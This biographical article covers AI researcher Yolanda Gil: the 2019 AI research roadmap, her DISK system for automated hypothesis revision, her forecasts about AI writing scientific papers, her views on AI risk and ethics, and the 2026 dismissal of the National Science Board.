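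Gil and Selman (2019), in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, count 91 participants from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial organisations. CRA's release notice, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US is Released* (2019), refers to over 100 members of the research community, which probably includes people who contributed without attending a workshop. Most were academics recommending more money for academic research, so they stood to benefit, though they also knew best what their laboratories lacked.

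The roadmap has three research themes, one from each workshop:

- Integrated intelligence is about combining separate abilities, such as understanding language and making plans, in one system and adapting it to a particular person or job. It also includes the study of human intelligence and the building of shared stores of knowledge that software can use.
- Meaningful interaction covers AI systems that work with people in teams, communicate by speech and other means, respect privacy, and let users correct their behaviour directly.
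- Self-aware learning means learning methods that can measure their own uncertainty. Such systems should also be able to learn from a few examples or from instruction, and make use of what they already know.

Gil and Selman worried most that universities could no longer do the experiments these themes required. Technology companies had the data, computers and engineers, and were hiring professors away. Google's Knowledge Graph, for example, held about a billion entities and 70 billion statements about them, but outside researchers had little or no access to it. Gil and Selman proposed an open equivalent in the roadmap. In the chapter of recommendations, they listed the provenance standard PROV among existing community efforts to make research resources easier to share.

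The open knowledge network was one part of a proposed "national AI infrastructure". Researchers would share datasets, software and test facilities, and compete in a series of public challenges, each building on the last. The infrastructure would also include two kinds of new institution. National research centres would each bring together several universities to study a broad problem such as trust in AI, with about 100 faculty, 200 engineers and 500 students. Mission-driven laboratories would develop AI in working settings such as hospitals, homes and schools. Each laboratory would have about 50 permanent AI researchers, about 50 visitors from the centres, 100 to 200 engineers and technicians, and 100 specialists and other staff. Both kinds of institution would need funding for at least a decade.

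The second main recommendation was to train more people, from schoolchildren to technicians retraining in mid-career, and to make ethics part of that training. The third was to protect and expand the government's existing grants for basic AI research, so that the new institutions did not take money from them.

In the roadmap, Gil and Selman forecast that even after 20 years AI systems would be "far from having general intelligent capabilities". That forecast now looks too cautious. They had illustrated the versatility of human intelligence with a quoted list of abilities that included generating language, proving theorems, summarising information and creating art. By late 2026, seven years into the 20-year period, general-purpose models could do all of these.

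Two later federal programs resemble the roadmap's recommendations. The National Science Foundation announced its National AI Research Institutes in October 2019 and funded the first group in 2020. Like the proposed centres, each institute links several universities around a broad theme. But a typical award is about $20 million over five years, far too little for the staff Gil and Selman had in mind. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers access to computing power, data and models, much as the roadmap's shared platforms would have.

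The roadmap and the government programs probably grew out of the same concerns, rather than one producing the other. President Trump had signed an executive order on American leadership in AI in February 2019, six months before the roadmap came out, and the CCC Blog cited the order's emphasis on research investment when it explained the project's aims. The institutes were announced only two months after the roadmap's release, which left little time for it to inspire them, although drafts had circulated since the spring. Gil did present the roadmap in Congress, at the Pentagon and at the White House, so officials could have drawn on it.

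### Fellowships and awards

Five scientific societies elected Gil a fellow between 2012 and 2024. The table gives the reasons, condensed from the citations and descriptions in her curriculum vitae.

| Year | Society | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AAAI | Intelligent user interfaces, knowledge capture, representations for web-based science, and leadership in the AI community |
| 2016 | ACM | Leadership in using AI to support science, and service to the community |
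| 2020 | American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | AI that supports scientific discovery |
| 2021 | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | Workflow systems for geoscience and scientific discovery |
| 2024 | Cognitive Science Society | Cognitive frameworks for scientific discovery and collaboration, and for managing to-do lists |

The first fellowship was partly for the work on interfaces and knowledge capture she began in the 1990s. The later ones were all for work on AI for science, and the last was also for her research on to-do lists, which her group did in the CALO project. AAAI and ACM honoured her service as well as her research, and she had already held office in both societies when they elected her. Their fellowships are therefore good evidence of her standing among AI researchers, but weaker evidence that scientists in other fields found her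 systems useful.

Her awards from the earth sciences are better evidence on that point. In 2019 she received the first Legacy Award from EarthCube, a National Science Foundation initiative to help geoscientists share data and software, for helping to shape its technical foundations and mentoring other researchers. She was an insider there too, however, having chaired its technology and architecture committee from 2014 to 2017. In 2022 she became the first computer scientist to receive the Geological Society of America's M. Lee Allison Award, which she was given for outstanding contributions to geoinformatics and data science.

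## AI for science, national advisory work and public positions, 2014 to 2026

By 2014 Wings could design and check an analysis, but a scientist still had to choose the question and ask for the result. Gil wanted AI to take on more of the research. She and fellow computer scientists Mark Greaves, James Hendler and Haym Hirsh made the case in *Amplify scientific discovery with artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in 2014. They argued that technology had sped up so much of science that the steps left to people now slowed it down, and that those steps also introduced errors and made results harder to reproduce.

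### From assistant to partner

The four imagined an "intelligent science assistant" that would summarise new research from around the world, suggest hypotheses that might confirm or contradict a scientist's current work, and rerun old analyses when a better method appeared. Their examples of early progress included Wings and Eureqa, a program that searches for hypotheses consistent with experimental data and designs further experiments to test the best ones. They thought such a program could become a real, though junior, participant in research.

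They also asked why so few scientists seemed interested, and suggested that one reason was the lack of a good way to measure how much AI helped, outside a few areas such as machine learning. This was also a problem for their own argument, which relied on promising examples. Gil still faced the problem 12 years later. AIhub's *#AAAI2026 invited talk* (2026) reports that her projects with scientists have no clear criteria for success, and that she has to judge them by watching the teams at work.

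In *Thoughtful artificial intelligence* (2017), published three years after the *Science* article, Gil proposed seven principles for AI systems that could be partners to researchers and work with knowledge and ideas as well as data. At the time, a researcher typically gave an AI system some data, an algorithm and a quantity to maximise. The table summarises the principles from her later explanations.

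| Principle | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Rationality | Act on knowledge about its task |
| Context | Understand why the task matters, and look beyond it in difficult or unusual cases |
| Initiative | Learn what it needs without waiting for people to supply it |
| Network | Find and use outside documents, services, sensors and people |
| Articulation | Justify its answers, compare alternatives and suggest better questions |
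| Systems | Combine easily with other systems |
| Ethics | Behave responsibly, and recognise and report its uncertainty and limits |

Some of this goes back to her earliest work. For example, Gil counted learning by experimenting with the world as part of "initiative", and EXPO had done this in simulation.

In *Towards Reflection Competencies in Intelligent Systems for Science* (2023), Gil listed six skills that an AI scientist would need. Researchers had worked mostly on four of them: gathering data, modelling it, searching for designs such as new drugs, and extracting information from publications. They had paid less attention to reflection and to creation, which covers new theories and inventions. By reflection, Gil meant forming a question, choosing a strategy to answer it, and relating the result to what scientists already know. Her group had been working on reflection since the mid-2010s.

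### DISK

Gil's team built a system for this, DISK (Automated Discovery of Scientific Knowledge), with Parag Mallick's cancer research group at Stanford University. DISK automatically returns to a question when more data appear. Gil, Garijo and colleagues (2017) observed in *Towards Continuous Scientific Data Analysis and Hypothesis Evolution* that scientists seldom do this and usually analyse a dataset once, then publish.

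It works as follows:

1. A scientist chooses a type of hypothesis and fills in the blanks, for example "protein X is present in patient sample Y".
2. DISK looks for a matching "line of inquiry", a strategy that experts have written in advance. This specifies which data to look for, which workflows to run on them and how to combine the results.
3. It searches a catalogue of datasets. If it finds suitable ones, it runs the workflows in Wings.
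4. A further workflow, which the team calls a meta-workflow, combines the results. It either gives the hypothesis a new confidence value or proposes a revised hypothesis.
5. DISK stores the result with its provenance and a link to the previous version. When relevant new data arrive, it repeats the analysis.

The team's example concerns a protein called PRKCDBP. Laboratory instruments count signals for each protein in a sample, and DISK compares the count with those for proteins known to be absent. It turns the comparison into a number between 0 and 1, 0.2 in this example. For a hypothesis about several samples, DISK combines p-values, which measure how surprising the data would be if the protein were absent. These numbers help scientists compare the evidence before and after an update, but a p-value isn't the probability that a hypothesis is true.

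New kinds of data can change the hypothesis itself. In a large study of colon cancer, researchers collected data on gene activity for nearly three years before they had data on proteins. A researcher with only the protein data might search for the standard form of a protein and find nothing. The genetic data could show that the patient's gene has a mutation that slightly changes the protein's form. DISK can then search for the mutant form and, if it finds it, revise the hypothesis.

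For its main published test, Gil's group tried to reproduce a 2014 study by Bing Zhang and colleagues. That study took two years and used patients' proteins to identify a new, fifth subtype of colon cancer. DISK found the fifth subtype too, but its lists of proteins and protein fragments differed from the originals by about 10 percent. Gil's group asked Zhang's team and learned that the original analysis had used several filters that the article did not mention. Adding the filters halved the difference.

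The group then varied the analysis. Different methods of identifying proteins gave results that differed by 35 percent, and some missed important proteins. Most published studies use only one method, so Gil took this as a reason to have AI try many. Doing so would show how much a result depends on the method, but a longer list of proteins may include more false detections, and trying many analyses raises the chance that one of them looks significant by luck. The group had a better check in a public competition in which dozens of teams predicted protein levels from the same data. DISK found the best combination of methods by trying the options systematically, and showed that using a separate model for each gene accounted for most of the improvement.

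When DISK reran the analysis with new patients, the first new samples fitted the five subtypes well. After the last ones, the program still produced five groups, but it divided the patients differently, and Gil's team could no longer tell whether these were the same subtypes. DISK had served its purpose by showing that a published finding might need revision, but the researchers had to work out what to do next and write new workflows to correct for differences between batches of samples.

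Like Wings, DISK needs people to prepare lines of inquiry and consistently described data. Large cancer repositories have such data, but many laboratories don't. The group later adapted DISK to brain research and used it to test whether a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease has a different effect at different ages on the size of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The group found that the effect varies with age (p = 0.011), although it tested only this one hypothesis.

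### "Will AI write scientific papers in the future?"

DISK was the main example in the presidential address that Gil gave to AAAI in New York on 9 February 2020. *AI Magazine* published the text in January 2022 as *Will AI write scientific papers in the future?*

Her argument starts from the faults of human scientists. They make mistakes, and she cited a graduate student who tried to reproduce a paper by two influential economists and found that they had left out some of their data. Scientists can also be selective, as when an AI system generated explanations for climate records that experts considered valid but had chosen not to mention in their papers. And scientists leave out details that others need to repeat their work, as Zhang's team had.

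Scientific questions are getting harder. The article reporting the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had more than 4,000 authors. Gil wondered what it would take to make discoveries on that scale more common. She reasoned that an AI system that knew enough about scientific methods to follow them might produce and write up its own findings, which would give scientists more time for creative work.

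She expected scientists and machines to do this together. The former world chess champion Garry Kasparov had observed that a weak player who worked well with a computer could beat a stronger player who worked less well with one. Gil concluded that scientists would have to think carefully about how to divide the work. Unlike a chess program, which only has to recommend a move, a scientific colleague has to explain, question and adapt. Her seven principles were meant to give machines those abilities.

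Gil also gave a counterexample to her argument. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin after he accidentally let mould contaminate a culture plate, and a perfectly systematic assistant might have prevented the accident. She suggested that scientists would lose interest in any problem that made them think "I could write an AI for that" and look for ones that needed human stubbornness or luck.

She answered yes to the question in the title and added that it might happen sooner than people expected, though she gave no date. She cited AI researchers' record of succeeding at ambitious projects, which is encouraging but weak evidence about this one. The faults of human scientists show that help would be useful, and DISK showed that software could carry out one kind of study from hypothesis to result, but neither shows that a machine could choose a question worth asking.

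She had been more specific five months before the address. *Glimpsing into the Future of AI* (Dawson, 2019) quotes her hope that in 20 years a scientist would arrive at the office and an AI system would tell them about interesting results it had worked on overnight.

### The forecast in 2026

Gil's prediction soon came true. By late 2026, AI systems were producing proofs of famous mathematical problems and writing papers to present them. AIhub reported that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most important open problems in mathematics, which he had produced with the aid of an AI model. Systems that work overnight and have a result by morning also arrived well before 2039, at least for research that needs only a computer.

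In her 2023 chapter, Gil expected that AI contributions would at some point deserve co-authorship. In the case of the Riemann hypothesis, however, AIhub described Alpöge as having produced the proof with the model as an aid.

Today's systems meet some of her seven requirements much better than others. They do best on "network" and "systems", since AI agents routinely search the web, run other programs and work in teams. They also show a good deal of initiative, often looking for facts or tools they lack. "Context" is harder to judge, because models can explain why a problem matters, but people still choose most of the important ones.

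Current AI systems only partly meet Gil's "articulation" criterion. Models can explain their reasoning in plain language and answer follow-up questions, but the headline of AIhub's article on the Riemann hypothesis described "a proof no human can read". A computer can check such a proof, but Gil wanted a partner whose arguments would persuade a colleague. The systems are weakest on "ethics", by which she meant recognising and reporting their own limits, because models still often give confident answers when they lack the knowledge to answer.

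Whether these systems satisfy "rationality" depends on what counts as knowledge. A scientist can read one of DISK's lines of inquiry and see why it chose a dataset. The systems that fulfilled Gil's forecast mostly learned from huge amounts of text, and a large language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. Gil still prefers explicit knowledge. At AAAI's 2026 conference, she told the audience that AI depends critically on knowledge and encouraged young researchers to build systems that capture and preserve it.

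They also developed in a different order from the four stages Gil listed in the address: AI that reproduces published articles, then AI as a research assistant, as a partner and finally as a co-author. Reproduction has turned out to be hard. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) found that leading models scored below 20 percent on replicating astrophysics research, although they beat human chemists on average in a test of chemistry questions. Those scores come from models available by early 2026, and newer ones are stronger. Still, Gil's own attempts at reproduction suggest why it is difficult. The article on the colon cancer study left out the filters, so even the most skilled reader could not have learned them from it.

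### Risk and responsibility

Gil's comments on the risks of AI are mostly about the people who build and use it. PC Magazine interviewed her in 2018, just after she became president of AAAI, for *Think AI Is Too Scary?*, which Fox News republished. She said the association had a strong responsibility to design systems that behave ethically and encourage ethical behaviour. She also said researchers needed to study how a system should respond to events and how it could recognise that it might do harm. She wanted them to lead this work before circumstances determined how AI developed.

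In the 2019 interview with Dawson, Gil said, "My first concern is the humans who deploy and operate AI systems". She said many organisations were using AI without safety engineering or any thought about the ethics of their particular use. She called for more work on policy, and for new degrees and careers in AI ethics and safety engineering. She also thought people were too ready to believe that a machine understood them because it had said hello, and advised them to think critically about what it could do.

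Gil has said little in public about loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop them, or about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. Yet her plans raise both issues. She wants systems that learn on their own initiative and use outside resources, and in 2023 she predicted that they would formulate their own research goals. Under her ethics principle, a system should report its limits, but the principle does not cover how people could check the report or overrule the system. Worrying first about the operators makes sense for DISK, which can only follow strategies that scientists have written, but it is a less complete answer for agents that choose most of their own steps.

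Gil still sounded hopeful about AI on an ISI podcast in May 2025. Moothedath (2025) took the title *My hope for AI is that it will make us better people* from the conversation and described Gil as giving reasons to stay optimistic.

In April 2026, Gil signed a more cautious message, which opens that year's AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. She and Raymond Perrault of SRI International, the report's co-chairs, wrote that AI "is scaling faster than the systems around it can adapt". They warned that standard tests were becoming too easy to distinguish the best models, that leading companies were disclosing less, and that independent tests did not always confirm what developers reported. They also wrote that AI in science had moved from speeding up single steps to attempting whole workflows. They recommended no policies and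 left readers to draw their own conclusions.

Stanford HAI lists 23 authors for the report, with Gil fourth, and many outside contributors. They counted 362 documented AI incidents, up from 233 in 2024, though wider use and better reporting may explain part of the rise. They found that companies publish results on their models' abilities far more consistently than results on safety and fairness, and cited research showing that making a model safer can make it less accurate. These findings are consistent with Gil's message but are not statements of her personal views. The team used ChatGPT and Claude to help edit the drafts, a limited form of the writing help that Gil had predicted in 2020.

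### The National Science Board

Gil's most senior advisory post in the US government was on the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation (NSF) and advises the president and Congress on science. She joined in 2024, and members serve six-year terms. The NSF funds much of the country's basic research, including some of hers. In the PC Magazine interview, she had argued for steady government funding over 10 to 30 years, citing speech recognition as a technology that took decades of research, some of it on ideas that failed.

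On Friday 24 April 2026, an email sent on behalf of President Trump ended the members' appointments immediately. Gil told the Associated Press that all 22 board members had received it. They had planned to meet in person in early May and were finishing a report on the state of American science, according to *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Gil called the dismissals "one more indication of the sweeping changes" the administration had in mind for the NSF. The previous year, the administration had tried to cut the agency's $9 billion budget by more than half, but Congress kept the funding.

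The email gave no reason. A White House spokesperson later cited a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Arthrex*, and said it raised doubts about whether members not confirmed by the Senate could exercise the board's powers. Members have not needed Senate confirmation since the law changed in 2012. Jefferson Powell, a constitutional scholar at Duke University, pointed out in Caltech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026) that if the decision does apply, dismissing the members does not solve the problem. Any replacements would also lack confirmation unless Congress changed the law.

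Gil also said that NSF directors had traditionally been people with solid research careers who knew the agency's procedures well, whereas the president's nominee, former deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill, had a background in finance and investments. By law, the president must give the board a chance to recommend candidates before appointing a director. Caltech reported that, as of 17 May, the White House had not announced when it would appoint new board members.
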